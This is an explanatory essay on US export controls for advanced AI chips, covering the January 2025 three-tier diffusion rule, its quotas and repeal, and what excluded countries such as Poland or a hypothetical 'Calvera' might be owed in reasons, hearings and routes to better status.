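# Tiered national access to AI chips and what is owed to excluded countries

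## How the United States controls AI chips abroad, and what an excluded country might be owed

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to much of the world through export controls, which forbid certain sales abroad or require sellers to get permission first. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most American controls on commercial technology. In January 2025, BIS published a rule that sorted the world's countries into three groups with different access to the chips. It never enforced the rule and announced its repeal in May 2025. BIS formally repealed it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also required sellers to seek licences for five countries: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The people and governments excluded by these rules had no vote on them. What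 the United States owes them, if anything, is disputed.

### What the chips are for

Most of the chips at issue are graphics processing units, or GPUs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), they supply the computing power that supercomputers and AI systems need to process enormous amounts of data. Developers use them to train a model, which means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, and then to run it for users. Both jobs can be split across many chips, and the largest models require this, so the number of chips matters as much as their quality. A government that wants local companies to train their own models, or wants its hospitals and ministries to run AI on machines inside the country, needs data centres with thousands of chips. The alternative is to rent computing power from data centres abroad, but then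 someone abroad can cut off access.

The official reason for the controls is that the same chips have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) lists weapons design, target recognition, cyber attacks and hypersonic missile guidance among the possible uses of models trained on such chips.

BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips count as advanced. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800. One that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers also scores 4,800, so a maker can't get a lower score by quoting a chip's slower speed on longer numbers. Since late 2023, data-centre chips scoring 4,800 or more have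 been in the most tightly controlled class. Regulators can also add up the TPP of many chips to set limits for a whole data centre or, as in the 2025 rule, a whole country.

### Licences and lettered groups

A licence requirement means that a shipment may go ahead only if BIS approves it. It is not a ban, but BIS can refuse or delay approval. The seller looks up the product on a control list, then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If the combination triggers a requirement, the seller applies for a licence, and BIS reviews the application with other departments. The buyer's government is not a party to the process. The requirement can apply again after the chips leave the United States, if the buyer resells them to a third country or transfers them to someone else in the same country.

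The chance of approval depends on BIS's licence review policy. Officials may start from a presumption of approval, start from a presumption of denial, or judge each case on its facts. BIS can change this policy without changing the licence requirement. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) changed the policy for some chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

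Sellers can sometimes skip the application by using a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions attached. But the regulations in BIS's *License Exceptions* let the bureau revoke any exception without notice on national security or foreign policy grounds, and order a shipment already on its way to be unloaded at the next port.

Destination matters most for present purposes, and BIS handles it by sorting countries into lettered groups. A country can sit in several at once.

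| Group | What puts a country there | Some members |
|---|---|---|
| A:1 to A:4 | Listing tied to one of four international export-control arrangements | Germany, Japan |
| A:5 and A:6 | An American list of favoured destinations | Japan (A:5), Israel and Taiwan (A:6) |
| B | A broad list, eligible for some licence exceptions | Brazil, Kenya, Malaysia |
| D:1 to D:4 | American concern about national security, or about nuclear, chemical and biological, or missile technology | Saudi Arabia, Vietnam |
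| D:5 | An American arms embargo | China, Russia, Haiti |
| E | Support for terrorism, or a unilateral embargo | Cuba, Iran |

D:5 is the country group that matters most in the chip rules, and the State Department, not BIS, determines which countries are in it. The State Department keeps the list of arms-embargoed countries, which prevails wherever BIS's D:5 list differs. Haiti and the Central African Republic are therefore grouped with China because of decisions about weapons that had nothing to do with computing. Cambodia left the group after the State Department dropped it from the embargo list in November 2025. BIS's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) made the matching change to the chip regulations the following February.

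### How the rules reach a factory in Taiwan

American companies design many of the leading AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make most of them. If the controls covered only goods leaving American ports, a buyer could buy directly from the factory, or from a server company in a third country.

The foreign direct product rule closes that gap. Suppose a Taiwanese factory makes an advanced chip and a Korean company sells it to a buyer in China. The chip never enters the United States and no American firm takes part in the sale, but BIS still claims authority over the chip if it meets two tests. The first is about how the chip was made. A foreign product meets it if it comes out of a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself the direct product of specified American technology or software (Holland & Knight, 2024). A circuit-etching machine built from American technology can be enough.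 The second is about where the chip is going or who will use it. If the chip meets both, the Korean seller needs a US licence, just as a Californian seller would.

Nearly every advanced chip meets the test about its origins. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* describes guidance on a related rule, in which BIS told companies they could presume that any chip inside a listed product was made with at least one American tool. The law firm interpreted this as a claim to jurisdiction over every such chip in the world.

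The destination test has therefore been the main limit on the rule's reach, and that limit has loosened over time. In 2020 BIS extended the rule to anyone using American technology to make chips for one company, Huawei. Before January 2025, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the version for advanced computing covered goods bound for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, except those also in A:5 or A:6. It then became worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope when it repealed the rest of the 2025 rule. Some see this as a condition on the use of American technology and others as power over other people's trade, and much of the later argument depends on which view is right.

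### From China to everyone else

The United States imposed its first broad controls, aimed at China, on 7 October 2022. BIS restricted advanced chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making them, arguing that China wanted AI in order to overtake the American military. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by making versions of its A100 and H100 chips for Chinese customers in which the link between chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, according to the Congressional Research Service. These versions were legal to sell, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used one of them for its language model.

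In October 2023 BIS rewrote the technical test, adopting the TPP threshold of 4,800 and adding a lower one of 1,600 for chips with high performance density (TPP relative to chip area). Without the density test, a buyer could have avoided the limit by ordering a larger number of smaller chips.

After reading reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China, BIS also extended the licence requirement to countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, again exempting those in A:5 and A:6. It would presume denial of applications for D:5 countries and Macau, and generally presume approval of the rest. A companion provision, restated in BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau wherever they operate, so it applies to a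 Chinese firm's office in Dubai.

Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) now needed American permission for their chips. BIS cited the risk of diversion, the movement of controlled chips from an approved buyer or country to one that is not allowed to have them. The question of what is owed to third countries starts here, because the controls restricted countries that were not their target.

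In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the last big step before the 2025 rule by restricting high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips depend on, and more of the equipment for making chips. Even then, most of the world, including Brazil and Malaysia, could buy advanced chips without a licence. The January 2025 rule would have ended that. None of the five countries named in November 2026 was in any part of Group D on BIS's December 2025 table, and Singapore was in the favoured group A:6.

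### Reasons, a hearing, a route up, and the chips themselves

Calvera is a hypothetical country that is under no arms embargo and trades with both the United States and China. A Calveran company orders 10,000 AI chips for a data centre. The American seller applies for an export licence, and BIS refuses, citing a risk of diversion.

Calvera's government might ask for reasons. If the answer is only "risk of diversion", Calvera can do little with it. BIS used similar wording in the November 2026 rule, which cited an "unacceptable risk of diversion" in the five countries. Perhaps a thousand earlier chips have gone missing, or the customs service is weak, or the company's real owner lives in Shenzhen. Each of these needs a different remedy, and Calvera cannot rebut a false charge without knowing what it is. It would also help to know how often BIS refuses applications for neighbouring countries.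 When a commenter asked for fuller licensing statistics, BIS answered in its 2023 rule that the law generally obliges it to withhold such information unless release is in the national interest. Calvera could also have trouble finding the right official to ask, because *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the 2026 rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

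A hearing goes further because Calvera gets to answer, and somebody with the power to change the decision has to consider the answer. In an appeal, that person is not the official who made the original decision. The closest thing available to a country as a whole is public comment on new rules, which does have some effect. BIS received 43 responsive submissions on the 2022 controls, replied to them by topic, and replaced a vague catch-all clause that companies had complained about. But this kind of comment addresses the wording of a rule already in force, and BIS judges its own work. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the bureau from having to ask for comment beforehand. BIS defended not doing so for the 2022 controls by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

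Calvera might also be owed a route to better status, in the form of published conditions that would move it to a more favourable group once it met them. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from D:3 and D:4 to A:5. The reasons it published in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) included military cooperation against Iran, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the UAE's own export controls. Calvera could copy the export controls but is unlikely to match the investment. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* remarks that the new status "sits oddly", given that the UAE is in none of the groups A:1 to A:4. BIS explained its decision on the UAE but gave no other country a set of conditions to follow.

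Malaysia had to guess at the conditions. In July 2025 it began to require permits for moving high-performance American chips through the country. In Export Compliance Daily's *New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI Chip Curbs* (2025), a former BIS official said this might lead Washington to exempt Malaysia from its coming rules. Sixteen months later Malaysia was one of the five. BIS may have had good grounds for including it, since having a permit law does not prove that anyone enforces it. But BIS had made no public promise that Malaysia could hold it to.

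None of these is a claim to the chips. Calvera could receive a full explanation and a fair hearing, learn exactly what to fix, and still be refused the chips because the evidence was against it. It could also get the chips through a private bargain with the White House and never receive an explanation. The two kinds of claim therefore need different arguments. A right to the chips would oblige somebody to supply them, perhaps despite a real danger, while a right to reasons would leave the decision with Washington and require it only to explain what it decides. Even explaining has a drawback if the reasons rest on secret intelligence.

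It also matters whether a government or a company is making the claim. The government seems the natural claimant, because BIS classifies countries and only a government can repair a customs service. But the company is the one that loses the order, and it may have done nothing wrong. In the UAE, BIS lets companies apply on their own behalf. Most Emirati buyers of AI chips still need a licence despite the country's new status, but a company can ask for approval to buy without one, and BIS will consider its compliance capabilities and track record. Approval can come with demanding conditions. Two Emirati AI companies that BIS has already approved must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again.

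Residents have the least standing. Neither a Calveran student who wanted to train models at home nor a patient whose hospital planned to use them ran the customs service, and neither can apply to BIS for anything. If Washington did explain its decision, it would most likely do so in a confidential note to the Calveran government, which might not want its citizens to read it.

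## The January 2025 rule and its three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule's official text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, then relaxed that requirement by different amounts for different countries. A buyer in Germany would hardly have noticed the rule. A buyer in Poland would have shared a national quota with other buyers, and a buyer in China would have faced refusal, as before. Sellers had until 15 May to comply, but BIS never enforced the deadline.

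### The 18 partners and everyone else

Commentators call the favoured group Tier 1. It had 18 members besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

A company from one of these countries could order as many chips as it liked for a site in any of them without a licence. It first had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to anyone located or headquartered outside the group without BIS's permission, and not to rent them to such outsiders for training the most powerful models. If the buyer's orders reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the seller also had to send the certificate to BIS.

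Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS continued to presume denial of export license applications for all of them.

BIS defined Tier 2 as all other destinations and never listed its members, which may be why counts differ. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), a critical commentary, puts the number at about 150 countries, while Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts it at about 120. The group included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Yemen, as well as 19 of the 32 members of NATO.

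The rule also divided the European Union. Ten members were in Tier 1 and seventeen were not, including Poland, Austria, Portugal, Greece and the three Baltic states. Goods normally move freely between EU countries, but a German company that wanted to resell its chips to a Polish one would have needed permission from the US government. Moving the data centre to Germany would not have fully solved the Polish company's problem, because the licence exception depended on where a buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters as well as on where the chips went. *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis by the economic research firm Rhodium Group, describes this as a fracturing of the EU's internal market.

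The rule did not make every Tier 2 country worse off. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed licences since 2023, with no published figure for how many chips they could expect. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, counts such countries among the possible beneficiaries because they would have gained licence-free small orders and a known quota. Poland, India, Brazil and Malaysia had needed no licence for most purchases, so the quota was a loss for them.

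### How chips could reach a Tier 2 country

A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these chips did not count against any national quota. The limit applied to the buyer's whole corporate group and to all its suppliers together, so a company could not get round it by splitting an order. The exporter had to supply the chips directly, not through a distributor, and had to tell BIS about any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or roughly 200 H100s. Officials wrote in a White House fact sheet that the overwhelming majority of orders would fall within the annual limit, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

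A larger order needed a licence, and its chips counted toward a national quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 through 2027. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its quota, then apply what it called a policy of denial. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count, and a chip that broke or left the country freed up its share. Sellers had to attach a purchase order to each application, and BIS planned to publish a running total for each country so that buyers could see how much was left. The quota was first come, first served. Every country in the group had the same quota, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, got as much as Malta, with about half a million.

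A government could raise this cap by up to 100 per cent by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. The fact sheet described arrangements that would align a country's export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States. BIS's own account of the assurances mentions only protecting chips in line with American national security interests, and not clean energy.

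Companies could also avoid the national cap altogether by becoming validated end users, meaning buyers that BIS had approved in advance. There were two types, depending on where the company came from.

A company from a Tier 2 country could apply to be a national validated end user. Approval covered a single country and came with its own quota, which rose every quarter until 2027. The quota started at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 and rose to about 100,000 H100s by the end of that year, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. The White House described the last figure as available "over the next two years". Several companies could each hold such a quota in the same country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that chips bought this way would not count towards the national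 cap. A country with three approved companies could therefore have had close to a million H100s by 2027, nearly twenty times its basic quota.

The conditions were demanding. An applicant had to:

- remove advanced chips and networking equipment made by Chinese and other Tier 3 companies from its supply chain;
- have a record of respecting human rights, or a credible plan to do so;
- have no ties to restricted military or intelligence bodies;
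- meet American government standards for cybersecurity, vet its staff, and keep guards or an intrusion alarm on site around the clock;
- tell BIS who its customers were, account for its chips twice a year and open its records to inspection;
- show that it could prove the chips had not left the country, for example by timing how long signals took to travel to nearby servers.

Approval also depended on the company's government, though BIS was inconsistent about how. Under one passage of the rule, Washington "may" seek assurances from that government before approving the company. Under another, the company is eligible only if the two governments already have an arrangement, and BIS may revoke its status if either government ends the arrangement. On the stricter reading, a Polish company with flawless security would have had to wait for Warsaw to reach an arrangement with Washington, and could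 later have lost its status because of a diplomatic quarrel.

A company from a Tier 1 country could apply to be a universal validated end user, which let it build data centres almost anywhere outside Tier 3 with a single approval. It could place no more than 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 per cent in any single Tier 2 country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. A company that placed 7 per cent in each of three Tier 2 countries would have had only 4 per cent left for all the others.

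The Tier 1 companies got a better application process as well as more room to build. BIS promised to decide their complete applications within 30 days and to add no requirements beyond the published ones. It made neither promise to national applicants, and it reserved the right to impose extra requirements on them depending on the risks it saw in their location. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded as the rule came out, Lennart Heim of the policy institute RAND said Microsoft could use one approval to build across Tier 2, while the Emirati company G42 would need separate approvals for Kenya and the UAE.

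### Poland's quota in numbers

Poland is a useful example because it is a US ally in NATO and a member of the EU. The orders below are hypothetical, but the limits come from the rule.

An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,831 with less rounding. Dividing the cap of 790 million by 15,831 gives about 49,900 chips, which matches the 49,901 that CSIS calculated.

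Suppose a Polish university orders 1,000 H100s. The order totals 15.8 million TPP, which is below the small-order limit, so it needs no licence and does not count against the national cap. A Polish cloud company then orders 20,000. This order needs a licence, which BIS presumes it will approve, and uses 316.6 million TPP of the cap. Poland has 473.4 million TPP left, enough for about 29,900 more H100s.

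A second Polish company wants 40,000 H100s, or 633.2 million TPP, but only the first 29,900 fit under the cap. If Poland has signed an arrangement and the United States has granted the full increase, the cap is 1,580 million TPP and the whole order goes through. If not, the company can rent chips or apply to become a national validated end user, assuming that BIS will consider it without an arrangement. An American cloud provider that owned the equivalent of a million H100s worldwide could put 70,000 of them in Poland under the 7 per cent limit. That is more than the entire national cap without the increase, and none of them would count against it.

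Poland could have had plenty of computing power on its own soil, but the easiest way to get it was to let an American company own it. Harithas expected this to happen across Tier 2. A local operator with a half-built data centre and loans to repay could not wait long for approval, and would probably lease the building to a large American cloud company that was already approved. A Polish hospital might have got the same service either way, but with an American owner the Polish government would have had less control over who could switch it off.

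### A fixed cap in a market of faster chips

BIS set the country cap in TPP, and Nvidia keeps raising the TPP of its chips, so the same cap allows fewer chips of each new generation. The table uses the chip ratings implied by CSIS's conversions, about 36,000 TPP for the B200 and 60,000 for the GB300.

| Limit | TPP | H100 | B200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 | 450 |
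| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 21,900 | 13,200 |
| Country cap with the full increase | 1,580 million | 99,800 | 43,900 | 26,300 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,900 | 140,700 | 84,400 |

CSIS extended the calculation and concluded that by 2027 the cap would cover only about 6,400 of the best chips if hardware performance kept doubling every 1.9 years, the rate estimated by the research group Epoch AI.

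The falling chip count is a little misleading by itself, because by this measure 13,200 GB300s can do as much work as 49,900 H100s. Poland would not have lost any computing power by buying the newer chip. But with a fixed total, it would have fallen further behind the developers of leading models every year, because they use each new generation of chips to build bigger clusters.

BIS based the quotas for national validated end users on a forecast of how fast the largest training clusters would grow, and those quotas were set to rise eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, while the country cap stayed fixed. At the start of 2025, the cap for all of Poland was a quarter larger than the quota of one approved company. By 2027 it would have been less than a sixth of the company's quota. BIS planned to review the quotas every year, but only to set them for the years after 2027.

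Whether 50,000 H100s was a lot therefore depends on the year. Heim pointed out in January 2025 that clusters of more than 20,000 chips had until recently been about the largest anyone built. CSIS put the price of the full quota at roughly $1.25 billion, and most Tier 2 countries had no plans to spend close to that much. The cap would have hurt the few that did. CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most, followed by India, because Malaysia's data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and India had about 3,000 megawatts planned.

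### The reasons BIS and its defenders gave

BIS's case for the rule began with the risk that advanced AI models would be misused. American intelligence agencies had judged that these models could support cyber attacks, make mass surveillance easier and help people without expert training to make chemical or biological weapons. BIS could act on these fears by controlling the chips needed to train the models. Heim (2025), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, describes computing power as a point of strategic leverage over the spread of AI. In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that supported the approach, makes a similar case for using chips to steer the power of AI towards the United States and its partners.

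Misuse by adversaries explains the Tier 3 restrictions but not the cap on Switzerland, which BIS justified mainly by the risk of diversion. BIS pointed again to Chinese companies' purchases through foreign subsidiaries, and argued that some risk existed even when the buyer was trustworthy and the country was an ally. There was evidence of heavy Chinese demand in at least one Tier 2 country, Malaysia, where CSIS reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity by 2027. Such leasing was often legal, but it let Chinese companies use chips that they could not have imported into China.

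The defenders also pointed to the limits of enforcement. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, said on ChinaTalk that BIS could not inspect every data centre in the world when it did not know where they all were. With worldwide licensing, it would at least know where large numbers of chips had gone. Harithas saw a similar logic in the caps, because fewer spare chips in circulation would mean fewer that could reach China. Both arguments justify a precaution against a whole group, whether or not any particular Tier 2 country has done anything wrong. Such a precaution is easier to administer than a judgement about each country, but it is harder on the countries that pose little risk.

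BIS had tried judging cases one at a time. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), a generally sympathetic account from a Washington think tank, traces the rule to months of negotiation over G42. The company sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft, and in return got Nvidia chips. American officials thought the result was good but the process far too slow to repeat for every country. A published set of quotas and conditions would be quicker and, as BIS repeatedly mentioned, more predictable, and predictability has some value to the buyer as well as the seller.

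The last reason was to keep the lead. In the White House fact sheet, officials wrote of "keeping frontier training at home", meaning the training of the most advanced models at a given time, and said that the world's AI should run on American rails. To serve this aim, BIS set the quotas for national validated end users about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it expected the most advanced models to need. Validated end users also needed its permission to train closed models outside Tier 1 with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any existing model had used, according to Carnegie. Exporting the weights of such models, the internal numbers that training produces, also required a licence.

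Poland could have eased a worry about diversion by tightening its customs checks and letting American inspectors count the chips, but no such step would have addressed the wish to keep frontier training in other countries. A Polish company that met every security condition would still have received a quota designed to keep it a year behind.

BIS defended the delay on grounds that do not depend on American advantage. It argued that staggering the spread of large clusters would give experts time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop protections before the next group of countries could train them. This is a serious argument if the models are as dangerous as BIS feared. But the rule made Portugal wait and not Spain, so BIS's argument still requires some evidence that Spain was safer.

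Defenders could add that the delay would have affected most people very little. BIS put no new restrictions on using even the most advanced models over the internet, so a Polish student could have kept using an American chatbot. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the limits mainly affected the few countries able and willing to build large AI data centres. Harithas thought this missed the point. He wrote that telling a country it was never going to win is very different from saying "you are not allowed to try".

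### Criteria, explanations and a way up

BIS published criteria for Tier 1. A country's government had to have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI to further the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. A government outside Tier 1, such as Poland's, could at least have learned from these criteria which subjects to raise.

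A country left off the list could not have learned how to qualify. BIS did not say how good a country's controls had to be or how it would judge whether the country had the right kind of ecosystem. It also described the ecosystem criterion in two ways. In explaining the rules for chips, BIS said the ecosystem had to serve common security interests, but in explaining the rules for model weights, which used the same list of countries, it said the ecosystem had to support activities with significant economic benefits. A country could meet one version of the criterion without meeting the other.

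The older country groups don't show how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the criteria either. According to the BIS table of those groups, Germany, Greece and Austria all belong to the four international export-control arrangements and to the favoured group A:5, yet only Germany was in Tier 1. Harithas suspected that Washington also had an unofficial criterion and looked for partners whose enforcement closely matched its own. He may be right, since membership of an arrangement proves little about how carefully a country checks its exports, but BIS published no comparison of enforcement.

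The Commerce Department did not publish its reasons for placing any individual country in Tier 1 or Tier 2, so outsiders had to guess. Harithas suggested that India's tradition of non-alignment and Switzerland's neutrality might have counted against them, that the Gulf states were outside the Western intelligence-sharing circle, and that Washington saw parts of Southeast Asia and eastern Europe as diversion risks. A country could address some of these objections more easily than others. Poland could improve weak customs enforcement, but Switzerland could hardly be expected to give up its neutrality to get more chips.

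Even people who followed the rule closely described its basis differently. Anthropic, an AI company that supported the controls, called the tiers a system based on national security risk in *Securing America's Compute Advantage* (2025). The think tank CSIS wrote in *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* that the division rested on each country's relationship with the United States. The two often go together, but a country can produce evidence that it is low-risk, while it is much less clear what evidence would show that its relationship with the United States is close enough.

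Countries had no published way to move into Tier 1. BIS could have added a country by amending the rule, perhaps after diplomatic talks, but it set out no application process, no timetable for reviewing the list and no conditions that would oblige it to reconsider. The yearly review it promised concerned the size of the quotas. Harithas compared the system to a train on which Tier 2 passengers could hope for business class but never first. He recommended clear "graduation requirements" and, if full Tier 1 status was out of reach, an intermediate tier with higher quotas for countries that strengthened their enforcement.

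A government could win the higher cap, but BIS left the terms for this open too. It did not publish a model agreement, promise the full increase to every country that gave assurances, or tell foreign governments how to apply. Washington might open talks on its own initiative. Otherwise, a company seeking a licence above the cap was supposed to use its application to mention its interest and supply contact details for the right foreign officials, whom the American side could then approach. The Polish government, for example, could have entered the process through a chip seller's licence application.

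BIS created a list, in paragraph (b) of a supplement to its regulations, for countries that had given assurances. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the regulations checked for updates on 28 July 2025, lists no countries under that paragraph's heading. This is weak evidence that the route was a sham, because the Biden administration had only a week to use it, and by July its successor had said it would scrap the whole rule. But with no government on the list, Poland had no example to show what Washington would ask for in return for a listing.

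## The rule's repeal and the country list of November 2026

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the new Trump administration announced through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that it would repeal the diffusion rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies, stifled innovation, and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

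BIS presented the second reason as a harm to American diplomacy, though a Tier 2 government might have made much the same complaint. BIS did not say that the rule had misjudged Poland or India, or that the United States owed either of them an explanation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" and to issue a replacement rule later, but he did not say which countries he trusted or how a country could earn that trust.

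### Eighteen months on the books

An agency normally repeals a regulation by publishing another regulation. BIS had published only a press release, in two versions. On the web page, BIS said it had "announced" a repeal, while in a PDF dated one day earlier it said it had "initiated" one. "Initiated" was more accurate, because the tiers and quotas stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months.

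In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether BIS had acted lawfully under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. GAO audits the executive branch for Congress. The Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a special procedure to disapprove the rule. If the disapproval becomes law, the rule has no force.

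GAO answered on 12 May 2026, almost exactly a year after the announcement. Its *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) treats the planned repeal and the refusal to enforce as separate acts. GAO concluded that the planned repeal was not yet a final action that Congress could review, because the Commerce Department had taken none of the steps needed to complete it. But the refusal to enforce was itself a rule, because it applied to every company the diffusion rule covered and changed how BIS would treat them in future.

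Commerce objected that it had only told the public how it meant to use its discretion, and had made no final decision. GAO replied that BIS had told its staff to stop enforcing the rule, without publishing a draft or asking for comments, which might have made the policy provisional. GAO also found that the Act's exemption for internal office procedure did not apply, since the policy freed companies from duties to seek licences and file reports.

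BIS had never sent the press release to Congress, so the law firm Pillsbury concluded that the 2025 rule was still in force and still bound companies. A seller that read the press release and then shipped 20,000 H100s to Poland without a licence would technically have broken the rule, and the government would have five years to bring a case. Pillsbury thought such a seller could argue that it had relied on the press release, but advised companies to keep checking their sales against the rule.

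GAO's finding changed little in practice, because GAO advises Congress and cannot make an agency enforce a regulation. Warren had the opinion printed in the Congressional Record on 18 May, and two weeks later BIS issued guidance that left the non-enforcement policy in place.

BIS could have fixed the legal defect by sending its press release to Congress, but if Congress had then overturned the suspension of the quota, Polish buyers would have been back under it. The Congressional Review Act protects Congress's right to be told about new rules and to reject them, but it gave Poland no right to be consulted about the quota or its suspension. The senator who invoked the Act was worried that the controls had become too loose.

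### What stopped working when BIS stopped enforcing

Warren had grounds for that worry. In January 2025, for the most tightly controlled chips, BIS had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' offices abroad into the diffusion rule's new worldwide requirement. Four months later it announced it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, so a seller could reasonably wonder whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia still needed a licence.

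Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies had used such subsidiaries to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered that the 2023 requirement had applied all along. It also told legitimate data centre operators that they could, until further notice, keep using chips they already had. If Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia did buy chips without licences during that year, BIS deserves some of the blame for leaving the matter unclear, and Malaysia's government should not take all of it.

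The suspension of the worldwide licence requirement also left a gap in the controls on chip factories. Under a separate rule from January 2025, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, a factory making an advanced chip for another company must presume that it is a restricted AI chip unless there is good evidence otherwise. That presumption matters only if a restricted chip needs a licence for its destination. After the suspension, a chip for a little-known firm in a third country might need no licence, and the firm could pass it to China. In a July 2026 letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren warned that Huawei had obtained chips this way before. She also complained that the promised replacement rule had still not appeared.

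### Drafts of a replacement, and a price for China

The administration had considered at least two ideas for the replacement. In May 2025, Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* reported that the new policy might become part of tariff negotiations. If it had, a country's access to chips would have depended partly on what it offered in trade.

A draft reported in early 2026, which BIS did not adopt, came closer to stating publicly what countries would have to do to get chips. According to 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*, countries wanting more than 200,000 chips might have had to invest in American AI data centres or provide security guarantees. If those chips were GB300s, they would have had about 15 times the computing power allowed by the 2025 country cap of about 50,000 H100s. Few countries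 would have reached the threshold, but those that did would have known what the US government wanted. The investment condition would have had little to do with security, because a country can invest in American data centres without doing anything to stop smuggling at home.

Meanwhile, in December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its second-best AI chip, the H200, to China, provided the US government received 25 per cent of an unspecified sum. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for a security review before going on to China, and the government collects its 25 per cent as an import tariff when they enter the United States.

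BIS also had to change its licensing policy, and in January 2026 it began to judge applications for these chips case by case, under conditions published in the Federal Register (2026). For each product, shipments to China and Macau can be no more than half of what customers in the United States receive. The buyer must screen its remote users, and production for China must not take factory capacity away from American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips.

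The Congressional Research Service doubts that the payment is legal. The Export Control Reform Act forbids fees in connection with licence applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Defenders can answer that the tariff is a tax on imports and might also apply to some chips that stay in the country. No court appears to have interpreted the ban on licence fees.

China stayed in the barred group, and BIS still presumed denial for chips above the technical limits. But companies seeking to sell H200s to Chinese customers now had a list of conditions to meet. The 2025 rule had not set out such specific conditions for Tier 2 governments to reach Tier 1.

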